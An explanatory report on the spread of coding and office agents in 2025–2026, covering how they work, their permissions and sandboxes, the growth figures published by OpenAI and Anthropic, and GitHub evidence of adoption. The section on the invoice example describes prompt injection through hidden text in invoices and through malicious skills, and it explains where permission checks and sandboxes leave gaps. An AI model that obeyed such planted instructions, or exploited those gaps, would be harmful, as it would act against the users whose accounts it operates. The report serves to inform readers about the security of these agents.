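# The rapid adoption of coding agents and personal-computer agents, and how far security practice has kept up

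## What these agents are and what they can reach on a computer

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, picks each step, and the program carries it out with tools such as a command line, a folder of files, a web browser or an email account. Programmers became the first large group of users in 2025. Over the following year, the companies that made coding agents released versions for office work and household errands, so people with no technical training can now let software read their files and act through their accounts while they do something else. It is unclear whether security practice has kept up, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents or protection against them.

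### The loop

Unlike a chatbot, which takes a message and returns a reply, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the loop as planning, acting, looking at what happened and adjusting until the job is finished or a person has to decide something.

An agent's language model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model's output is either a reply to the user or a request to run one of those tools, for instance one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to everything the model has received so far, and sends it all back. The model then produces its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

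In this design, the user's request, the contents of a file and the text of a web page all reach the model in the same stream. Anthropic (2026), responding to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST, wrote that an agent cannot reliably tell a tool's genuine output from instructions planted in it. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker.

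The border between chatbot and agent is blurry in practice, since a fair amount of chatbot use involves tools and a fair amount of agent use is just conversation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage data by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, counted how often each of the company's products called an outside tool. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included such a call, compared with 21.9% for ChatGPT.

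### A folder of invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper asks Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to turn a folder of supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. Cowork is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its permissions in some detail. The set-up described below is current as of October 2026.

Before the agent runs, the bookkeeper connects the folder. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the agent can read and write local files only in folders the user has connected. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the individual plans run in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and access the user's computer through a desktop app. The invoices the agent opens therefore leave the bookkeeper's computer, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states.

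In the first round, the model receives the request, any standing instructions the bookkeeper has saved, and a memory of earlier chats, unless the bookkeeper has turned that memory off. The model then requests a list of the folder's files, and at this point nothing on the computer has changed.

Then it opens the invoices, which were written by suppliers. Any stranger who knows the firm's address can also send one. An invoice could contain instructions in white type on a white background, which the bookkeeper can't see but a program that extracts its text would read as usual. Anthropic trains the model to refuse planted instructions and scans incoming content for them, but tells users that the chance of a successful attack is still above zero.

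Next, the agent writes a short program to extract each supplier, date and amount, and runs it on Anthropic's servers. If the program fails on a badly scanned page, the model gets the error message back as a result and tries another approach. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to script this recovery in advance.

The agent can damage files on the bookkeeper's own disk when it saves the spreadsheet, because it has write access to the whole connected folder, including the original files. Before permanently deleting a file, Cowork shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. This prompt doesn't cover overwriting, so the agent could still replace the figures in last quarter's spreadsheet with wrong ones.

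Finally, the agent checks its work and finds, say, an invoice with no tax number. It could search the bookkeeper's mail, look at the supplier's website or write to the supplier. In a similar example from Anthropic, an agent filing travel receipts finds a hotel charge above the nightly limit and pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Each of these steps needs more access than the original job did, and in a mailbox or on a website the agent also reads new text written by outsiders.

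Whether the agent asks before using a connected service depends on the mode:

- In Manual, the agent asks the user to approve an action, except for tools that the user has already marked "Always allow".
- In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and stops those it flags as risky. Tools marked "Always allow" bypass the check unless the service labels them destructive.
- In Skip, the agent neither asks nor undergoes a check, apart from tools that the user has set to "Always ask".

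Anthropic warns that Auto's check can miss risky actions, but is making Auto the default on every plan except Enterprise, which starts in Manual. Auto and Skip are both auto-approve settings, which let the agent act without asking each time.

Anthropic says prompt injection is dangerous only when two conditions both hold: the agent can read material from sources the user doesn't already trust, and it can take actions that would hurt the user. The invoice job meets the first condition because invoices come from outside the company. If the agent can only fill in a spreadsheet, an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can do little more than falsify the spreadsheet, though a false account number in a list of payments would still be harmful. If the agent can also read and send email from the bookkeeper's mailbox, the attacker can try to make it forward company correspondence to a stranger.

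### What a sandbox holds in, and what it leaves out

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Cowork's environment on Anthropic's servers is a sandbox. It cannot reach the user's home or office network, and Anthropic removes it when the session ends. The on-device version was only partly sandboxed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and code that the model wrote ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The loop, including its file reads and writes, ran directly on the user's computer, subject to a permission system.

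Even the newer arrangement leaves some of the agent's access unrestricted. Isolation controls where code runs, but not what the agent does through a mailbox the user has connected. An organisation's limits on network traffic don't apply to Cowork's web search or to its connectors, which link it to outside services. When the agent operates the screen directly by clicking and typing, no sandbox separates it from the applications the user has approved. It can use those applications to change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt doesn't cover these actions.

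A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent does. For example, a skill might tell the agent how to lay out a firm's expense reports. An attacker who writes a skill doesn't need to disguise commands as data, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Plugins bundle skills with connectors and helper agents. Some plugins also install programs on the user's computer, and Anthropic notes that these run with the same permissions as any other program there.

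### Four kinds of agent

| Kind | Examples | Where it runs | Whose accounts it uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent | Claude Code, Codex | The programmer's machine, or a vendor's server for cloud tasks | The programmer's own login and code-hosting account |
| Work agent | Claude Cowork, ChatGPT Work, dots | Largely the vendor's servers; desktop apps add access to the user's computer | Email, calendar, chat and file accounts that the user connects |
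| Browser agent | Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome | Usually the user's own browser | Any site where the user is logged in |
| Self-hosted assistant | OpenClaw | The user's own computer or server | Accounts and keys that the user supplies |

Coding agents started out on the programmer's machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the command-line version of Codex as a local agent. A program started from the command line ordinarily has the same permissions as the person who started it, so unless a sandbox restricts it, it can read passwords and access keys stored in other folders. Cloud versions replace this exposure with a different one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe Codex Cloud, which gives each task its own isolated workspace containing the project's code and keeps working while the programmer's computer sleeps.

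Work agents get most of their reach from connected accounts. ChatGPT Work can use Slack, Google Drive, Outlook and similar services through plugins. The desktop version can also use local files and operate other applications, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, each have a computer in the cloud. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reported that at launch a dot used read-only connections for research it began unprompted, and that users could set which actions it could take alone, which needed approval and which it could never take.

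That reach grew within weeks. By December 2026, according to Mediasat, a dot could, with the user's permission, sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager. Payments have stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of its release notes, describes a wallet that hides the real card number from the agent and requires a face or fingerprint check before each purchase.

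A browser agent has access to sessions already open in the browser. Claude in Chrome can see the page the user is viewing, even if it is behind a login. An earlier OpenAI product worked in a remote browser instead. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses at a login and asks the user to take over. This keeps the password out of the conversation. The remote browser may still be logged in afterwards, which is presumably why OpenAI tells users to clear that browser's data after sensitive work.

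Self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw can do much the same jobs as dots, and Shipper (2026) likened dots to OpenClaw in *Vibe Check* on the day dots came out. The difference is that OpenClaw users look after the machine themselves, which includes deciding whether anyone on the internet can reach its controls.

All four kinds of agent normally act as the user. A message the agent sends arrives under the user's name, and Anthropic holds the user responsible for it.

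### Release dates

- February 2025: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
- April 2025: Codex. The first release was limited in scope and worked only from a command line, as Johnston and colleagues note.
- 2025: the browsers Comet, from the search company Perplexity, and Atlas, from OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls testing Atlas's agent mode that year and finding that it tended to stop after a few minutes.
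- November 2025: OpenClaw, under an earlier name.
- January 2026: Claude Cowork.
- 2 February 2026: the Codex desktop app, for Mac, a date that comes from LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex users more than tripled since beginning of 2026* (2026).
- 9 July 2026: ChatGPT Work. On the same day OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and said it would begin to retire Atlas.
- 29 September 2026: dots, at first only on the dearer plans, with personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK excluded.

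The release dates for Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots come from OpenAI's publications, and those for Claude Code, Comet, OpenClaw and Cowork are the commonly given ones. A release date can mean the day a few subscribers got the product or the day most people could get it, and for dots those were about two months apart. Any measurement of how long a safeguard took to arrive depends on which date is used.

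### Why the usage figures don't line up

Companies generally report whichever measure suits them, whether daily, weekly or monthly users, downloads or revenue. Somebody who opens an agent every Monday appears in each weekly count but in only one daily count out of seven, so the daily figure can never exceed the weekly one, nor the weekly the monthly. According to Mediasat, which cites a Business Insider report, OpenAI gave ChatGPT one billion monthly users in June 2026 and more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December. The monthly figure for December must have been at least as large as the weekly one, so monthly users grew by at least roughly 20%.

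Each company decides who counts as an "active" user. If a scheduled task runs every morning but its owner never opens the app, the company can choose whether to count that person. Later counts under the same product name may also cover different behaviour, because Codex now shares an app with ChatGPT Work and Anthropic is merging Cowork into ordinary chat.

Counting users also doesn't show how much they use agents. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's two products had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output for individual users, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Among business customers, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output.

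Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a program, because one person may install it on three machines, update it weekly or abandon it after an hour, and automated build servers download fresh copies all day. Panto's *Codex AI Statistics* (2026), a vendor's compilation and so a weak source, puts downloads of the command-line Codex package at 41.8 million for May 2026, while Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported a little over 5 million weekly users for Codex as a whole in early June. Stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, are an even weaker measure, because a star is a public bookmark that takes one click and stays in place even if the person never runs the software.

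Companies can rank in the opposite order by revenue than by users. According to figures relayed by Mediasat, OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about $10 billion in quarterly revenue, while Anthropic had disclosed about 40 million customers and took in $17 billion. That is roughly $100 per OpenAI subscriber and $425 per Anthropic customer, which are comparable only if "subscriber" and "customer" mean roughly the same thing. Both revenue figures cover the whole company, so neither shows how much people spend on agents.

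For security, it would be more useful to know how many agents are running and what each can reach than how many people use them. User counts are a poor guide even to the number of agents running, since Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at once at some point in a given week.

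## What the companies' own user and revenue figures show

OpenAI publishes user counts for its agents, while Anthropic mostly publishes revenue. OpenAI's count rose from under 1 million weekly users in early February 2026 to more than 35 million at the end of September. The early figures cover only Codex, but those from July onwards also include ChatGPT Work, so part of the rise comes from counting a second product.

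### OpenAI's weekly users

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | under 1 million | Codex | Thibault Sottiaux, head of Codex, looking back in July |
| Early March | over 1.6 million | Codex | OpenAI, to the press |
| Early April | over 3 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| Mid-April | over 4 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI's website |
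| 12 July | 6 million | **Codex and ChatGPT Work from here on** | Sottiaux |
| 14 July | 8 million | Both | Sottiaux, on X |
| 21 July | 10 million | Both | OpenAI announcement |
| About 21 August | about 20 million | Both | Sottiaux, on X, and leaked internal data |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Both | OpenAI's developer conference |

虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, relays two sources for the August figure. Sottiaux posted that Codex had passed 20 million active users that week, and CNBC obtained internal data that put OpenAI's coding and work agents together at about 20 million. Even OpenAI's own staff now seem to use the name "Codex" loosely for this wider group of products.

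The September figure comes from OpenAI's DevDay conference, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI gave a new total for paying ChatGPT subscribers at a press briefing on 2 December, but Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) doesn't include a newer count for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

All of these are OpenAI's own numbers, and the company chose when to release them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) interprets the June announcement as an attempt to win back attention from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI therefore had a reason to announce good weeks and stay quiet about flat ones, though that isn't evidence that the counts are wrong. It published five milestones in ten days of July, then one in August and one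 in September, which fits that pattern.

### What came before each jump

OpenAI released the Codex desktop app on 2 February and a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex, a few days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that Codex had grown by about 50% in a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. He publicly put the rise in users at 60%. OpenAI also extended Codex to its free plans.

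By early March, more than 1 million people had downloaded the Codex app, and Codex was processing five times as many tokens a week as before the new model (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). Tokens grew faster than users, so the average user was also giving Codex more work. By mid-April, Codex had 4 million users, and OpenAI was recruiting consulting firms to bring it into large companies (NeuronFeed, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal for the user figure). Those partnerships came too late to explain the earlier growth.

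The July jump followed several changes that OpenAI made at almost the same time. On 9 July, it released the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and the merged desktop app. It then temporarily lifted the limit on paying subscribers' use of the agents in any five-hour period. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about double the previous peak, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The combined count reached 6 million on 12 July and 7 million about a day later. OpenAI had announced 8 million by 14 July, a date given in Cumhuriyet's *ChatGPT'nin yapay zeka odaklı yeni modeli 9 milyon aktif kullanıcıya yaklaştı*.

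Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed. A better model might attract programmers from a rival, while the merger put an agent in front of people who had opened ChatGPT to ask a question. The difference is important for security because people who find an agent in an app they already have may know much less about what it can access than people who went looking for one.

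In late February, Sottiaux told Kahn that OpenAI wanted to extend Codex to workers without technical training, and acknowledged that significant work on security remained. ChatGPT Work came out more than four months later. OpenAI could have finished much of that security work by then, so the launch wasn't necessarily premature.

Competition also led both companies to loosen limits. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for one of its models, 董 reported.

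### How fast the count doubled

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than sixfold growth between the launch of the desktop app on 2 February and 2 June. Sixfold growth is about 2.585 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 6), which over 120 days gives a doubling time of about 46 days.

The count rose sevenfold from 2 June to 29 September, from 5 million to 35 million. This is equivalent to doubling about every 42 days.

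The same method gives very different answers for shorter stretches:

| Period | Products counted | Growth | Days | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March to mid-April | Codex | 1.6 to 4 million | about 42 | about 32 days |
| Mid-April to 2 June | Codex | 4 to 5 million | about 48 | about 150 days |
| 21 July to 29 September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 to 35 million | 70 | about 39 days |

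All of these figures are rough, because OpenAI tends to announce round numbers with "more than" in front. The number of users in February is also uncertain. Sixfold growth to 5 million implies about 830,000 users when the app came out, but in March OpenAI told Kahn that 1.6 million was more than triple the number before GPT-5.3 Codex, which implies at most about 530,000. Starting from 530,000 would cut the doubling time for February to June from 46 days to about 37. Axios first reported the growth to 5 million as fivefold, then corrected it to sixfold.

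Codex grew very quickly until the middle of April and then much more slowly, although the doubling times of 46 and 42 days, taken alone, look like steady growth that sped up slightly. If it had kept doubling every 46 days after 2 June, it would have had about 9 million users by 12 July. OpenAI counted 6 million that day, including people who used only ChatGPT Work. On 21 July OpenAI said that the combined figure of 10 million was nearly double the figure from earlier in the month, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. If so, the count at the start of July was probably not far above the 5 million of a month before.

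The 42-day doubling time therefore reflects both growth in the use of Codex and the addition of a second product. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 35 million use Codex. If, for illustration, half of them used only ChatGPT Work, Codex would have grown from 5 million to 17.5 million users, doubling about every 66 days. Growth measured from 21 July isn't affected by the change in definition, because the starting and ending figures both cover both products. It still reflects a newly launched product spreading through a very large existing audience, and such growth usually slows. From about 21 August to 29 September, the doubling time had already lengthened to around 48 days.

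Extrapolating this growth soon gives implausible results. If the number of users kept doubling every 42 days, the agents would have 1.2 billion weekly users by early May 2027, as many as all of ChatGPT had in September 2026. The agents' 35 million users were about 3% of that audience. How quickly this share rises depends partly on how OpenAI arranges its app, and the share may soon be hard to measure. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI* that the company plans to merge the Chat and Work modes. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to count someone who asks a question and gets a finished spreadsheet as an agent user.

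The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) pointed out that the 10 million were weekly users, not paid seats, so the count also includes people who pay nothing. That is reasonable for a study of security, since an attacker can hijack a free user's agent too, but it makes the count less useful as a sign of how much people rely on the product.

### Claude Code's revenue

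The official figures for Claude Code are mostly run rates. A run rate is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year, so it changes faster than the revenue a company has collected.

In September 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Code's revenue run rate was more than $500 million and that use had grown more than tenfold in the three months after its full release, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). A month later an unnamed source told Reuters that the run rate was nearly $1 billion, according to Inc. Russia. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was more than $2.5 billion, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic's two figures imply that the run rate grew fivefold in a little over five months, doubling about every ten weeks.

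This is slower than the growth in Codex users over the following months, but the two measures aren't comparable. Revenue can rise because more people use a product, because each person uses more of it, or because the price goes up. The Information reported on more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, where the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026 and the cost per user more than doubled. Total spending at those companies must therefore have risen more than sixfold. 虎嗅网, which relays those figures, reports that Weave's customers kept paying because many engineers didn't want to switch.

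In April, OpenAI and Anthropic also released models that cost more to use through their APIs, and took steps to make business customers pay those prices instead of steeply discounted ones. Willison, who described these changes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, thinks the companies could make them because agents had become valuable enough to businesses. By comparison, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but only 50 million paying consumers.

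### The prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company must give US regulators before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. It added third-quarter figures on 2 November, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than a milestone posted on X.

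Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million. According to the research firm Sacra, the customers above $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of the twelve-month total, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. That averages $2.2 million a year for each large customer and roughly $230 for each small one. The overall average of about $425 per customer in a quarter is therefore a poor guide to either group.

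Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. The increase could come from more employees using Claude, agents running for longer, or customers building Claude into their own products.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some large buyers make coding tools. 虎嗅网 says that Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot run on Claude, and that Anthropic's main source of income is selling model access, not Claude Code. A programmer who uses Claude through Cursor adds to Anthropic's revenue without using Claude Code.

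Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This matters for security because Anthropic identified these customers only after they had bought a great deal of computing from it.

The prospectus contains less information about the agents themselves. Rijo (2026), who examined it as a product document in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, found few concrete product figures. Anthropic claims that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". This would be expected, since Cowork came out almost a year later, when Anthropic had many more customers to offer it to. The claim also doesn't show how many people use either product.

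One figure does separate office workers from programmers. On Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Low spending doesn't imply low exposure, because the product can read an employee's files and operate business software. An agent that summarises ten emails a day costs little to run but still needs access to the whole mailbox.

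Mediasat noted that Anthropic didn't divide its 40 million customers into consumers and businesses. The amended filing also left out October revenue, which would have shown whether growth recovered after the summer. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reported that the filing added no detail on how much income comes from distillation, in which other developers buy a model's output to train their own systems. These purchases count as revenue even though nobody is using an agent to do a job.

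### The summer of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Revenue would double in about 71 days at the second quarter's rate and about 166 days at the third's. Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion). These figures are solid evidence of a company-wide slowdown, but they don't show whether Claude Code slowed too.

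The figures for Claude Code itself are estimates from TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, as reported by 虎嗅网. They put Claude Code's run rate at $14.26 billion on 6 July, $14.5 billion on 3 August and $15.12 billion on 10 August. It grew 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Most of that increase came in the last week, and growth over the four weeks to 3 August was only about 1.7%.

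These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For Claude Code, TickerTrends started from the $2.5 billion that Anthropic disclosed in February and extended it with its own data. By August, its estimate was six times that figure. TickerTrends had no official revenue figure for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assigned 45% of that to Codex. Because the share is fixed, the 20.8% is the estimated growth of OpenAI's business revenue, and it would be the same if TickerTrends had assumed 30% or 60%. CNBC reported that OpenAI's business run rate had risen by about half since the start of the quarter, which supports the general direction.

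The slowdown has several possible explanations. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies had begun to question their AI bills before the summer, and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put more weight on competition and thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical use. He also mentioned claims that business use drops in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. 虎嗅网 suggested that most of the programmers who were easy to convert had already adopted Claude Code.

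The number of people using OpenAI's agents doubled between 21 July and late August, when growth should have slowed if customers were cutting back on AI generally. Businesses may have spent more cautiously while individuals tried a newly released product at little or no extra cost. I think competition is a more likely explanation, since OpenAI's business revenue was rising at the same time. But without a user count from Anthropic, we can't tell how many people switched from one agent to the other and how many added a second one.

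## What code repositories and surveys show about programmers

Anthropic publishes no user count for Claude Code, and OpenAI chooses when to release its own. Public software projects on GitHub provide evidence that neither company controls. Anyone can read their files and history, where coding agents often leave traces. Researchers estimate that 22% to 29% of a large sample of established projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Surveys give much higher figures. In a mid-year survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 90% of professional developers said they used coding agents at work at least weekly. Both figures can be right because the first counts only projects with visible traces of agents, while the survey counts people.

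### The marks an agent leaves

A project on GitHub is stored as a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, each with an author, a date and a short message. They often prepare commits on a branch, a parallel version of the project, and then open a pull request, a request for the people in charge to merge the branch into the main version.

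A coding agent can leave a repository trace at each of these points. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogue the marks of several dozen agents. The main kinds are these:

| Trace | Example | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-author line | A line at the end of a commit message that names Claude as co-author | An agent helped with this commit |
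| Bot account | Devin and Jules, Google's coding agent, have GitHub accounts of their own | An agent made this change or took part in it |
| Branch name | A name that begins with "codex/" or "copilot/" | An agent prepared this set of changes |
| Label | The tag "codex" on a pull request | An agent prepared this set of changes |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code | Somebody set up an agent for this project |

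Researchers need to look for several kinds of trace because different agents leave different ones. On 20 October 2025, a search of GitHub found about 2.7 million commits with Claude's usual co-author address and only 305 with Codex's. A search for Codex's branch names the same day found 2.1 million matches, so looking only at commits would have missed almost all of its work.

Programmers who keep an agent's configuration file on their own machine may still name it in .gitignore, a public list of files to leave out of the shared project. Robbes and colleagues count that entry as a trace of the agent too.

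To test their search patterns, the researchers drew random samples of about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests, and two of them inspected each item. They found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, plus a few dozen borderline cases. They had already dropped some ambiguous patterns, such as the filename CONVENTIONS.md, which the makers of the agent Aider recommend but many projects use for coding rules addressed to people. The patterns are nearly always right when they flag an agent, and the larger error comes from the agents they miss.

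### Established projects

In its main count, the same team searched 128,018 GitHub projects, excluding copies of other projects. Each had at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had been active in the previous three months. Very few of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects meet these criteria, which select for software that somebody maintains and at least a few other people have noticed. The team estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects in the sample had adopted a coding agent as of 21 February 2026.

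The lower bound counts projects with at least one visible trace of a coding agent. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives a full breakdown from a rerun in early April, when 127,670 of the projects were still available. In that run, 18,768 projects had an agent file or named one in .gitignore. Another 15,015 had neither, but had commits that the team could link to an agent. The total is 33,783 projects, or 26.46% of those still available.

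The upper bound includes a guess at how many projects use agents without leaving visible traces. Of the 18,768 projects with files, only 64.66% also had agent-marked commits. The team assumed that the same percentage applies to agent-using projects without files. Since 15,015 projects without files had agent-marked commits, the estimated total for that group is about 23,222. Adding the 18,768 projects with files gives 41,990 projects, or 32.89%.

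This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some projects with a configuration file but no marked commits may have tried an agent once and dropped it, which would make the upper bound too high. But programmers who keep an agent's files out of the project may also be more careful than average to keep its name out of the commits, which would make the bound too low. To check for abandonment, the team examined the 500 projects whose share of agent-marked commits had dropped to zero from the highest levels. Half of them had since added or edited an agent's configuration, so they had probably hidden their agents rather than stopped using them.

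| Date of analysis | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-October 2025 | about 15% | about 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 26.46% | 32.89% |

The lower bounds are safer to compare, because the upper bound rose by more than three points within about two weeks while the lower one barely moved. A run at the end of October 2025 gave a range of 15.85% to 22.60%. The lower bound rose by a little under 2 points a month from mid-October to February, then by about 3 points a month until April. The team's timeline of first traces also turns sharply upward at the start of 2026, soon after several companies released stronger models.

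Some of this rise could come from better detection, since the team kept adding search patterns. The measure is also close to a running total, so a project that accepted one agent-marked commit in March 2025 still counts as an adopter a year later, even if nobody there has used an agent since.

Younger projects adopted agents more often than older ones. In April, 29% of the youngest tenth of the established projects had agent files, compared with 11% of the oldest tenth. Large projects also adopted agents more often than small ones, at 20% for the largest tenth by lines of code and 8% for the smallest. The difference by size is a little surprising, because many programmers think agents work best on new code, with no existing code around it to break.

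Adoption varied widely between organisations. In the February data, 17% of projects from 20 large organisations had agent files, compared with 12% of the whole sample. The share was 26% at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the Copilot agent, and 2% at the infrastructure software company HashiCorp. All 48 projects of ioBroker, a home-automation platform, had agent files.

Projects that count as adopters under this definition may use agents very little. Among established projects with agent files and at least ten later commits, 24% had no visible agent commits in April, and 20% showed signs of an agent in more than a fifth of their commits. Larger projects were more likely to have adopted an agent but tended to use it for a smaller share of the work.

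Agent-assisted commits are also larger than human ones, so reviewers have more to read in each. In the February analysis, the median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a commit with only human authors and 4 for one by an ordinary bot, such as a program that updates version numbers. Commits that added more than 1,000 lines were almost twice as common with an agent.

The researchers also classified 790 commits by Claude Code. About 36% added features, 30% fixed bugs and 7% were chores such as updating build scripts. In a set of 88,704 human commits that Zeng and colleagues classified, 17% added features and 31% were chores. Agents are most common in young projects, which have more features left to write, and older kinds of bot already do many of the chores, which may explain the difference.

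### Projects that began after agents arrived

The main count left out every project created after 29 August 2025, the day the team drew its sample. In their June 2026 follow-up, Robbes and colleagues applied the same thresholds and search patterns to 12,794 newer projects. Between 71.83% and 76.15% had adopted an agent, more than twice the rate among established projects in the same month.

The newer projects also relied on agents more heavily. Of those with agent files, 42% had agents visibly involved in more than a fifth of their commits, about double the share among established projects. In a comparison by programming language, agents were visibly involved in close to 30% of commits in the median newer project, compared with about 10% in the median older one.

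Even these shares are probably too low. The median commit with no agent mark added 10 lines in established projects but 29 in new ones. The researchers think many of the unmarked commits came from agents whose users had turned the marks off, or from agents that never leave any. They haven't confirmed this, and new projects may simply involve larger changes, but people working by hand are unlikely to have written nearly three times as much per commit, so hidden agents are a likely explanation.

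New projects are a poor guide to software in general, partly because of how they were selected for the sample. Each one had to reach 5,000 lines, 100 commits and 10 stars within about seven months, and an agent makes the first two much easier. If half of all new projects used agents, and those projects were three times as likely to pass the thresholds in time, the sample would show 75% adoption. The researchers raise this possibility, and their breakdown by age is consistent with it. Of the youngest new projects, which had the least time to pass the thresholds, 72% had agent files, compared with 44% of the oldest. A real rise in adoption during early 2026 would produce the same pattern, so the breakdown doesn't show how much of the difference is due to selection.

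Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, with topic tags such as "openclaw", "agent-skills" and "claude-code". The new projects use Rust about twice as often as established projects, and Java less than a quarter as often. One individual created 110 of the projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft did. Banks and hospitals mostly run on older code, so the figures for established projects are a better guide to how widely agents are used on such code.

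### A later count of pull requests

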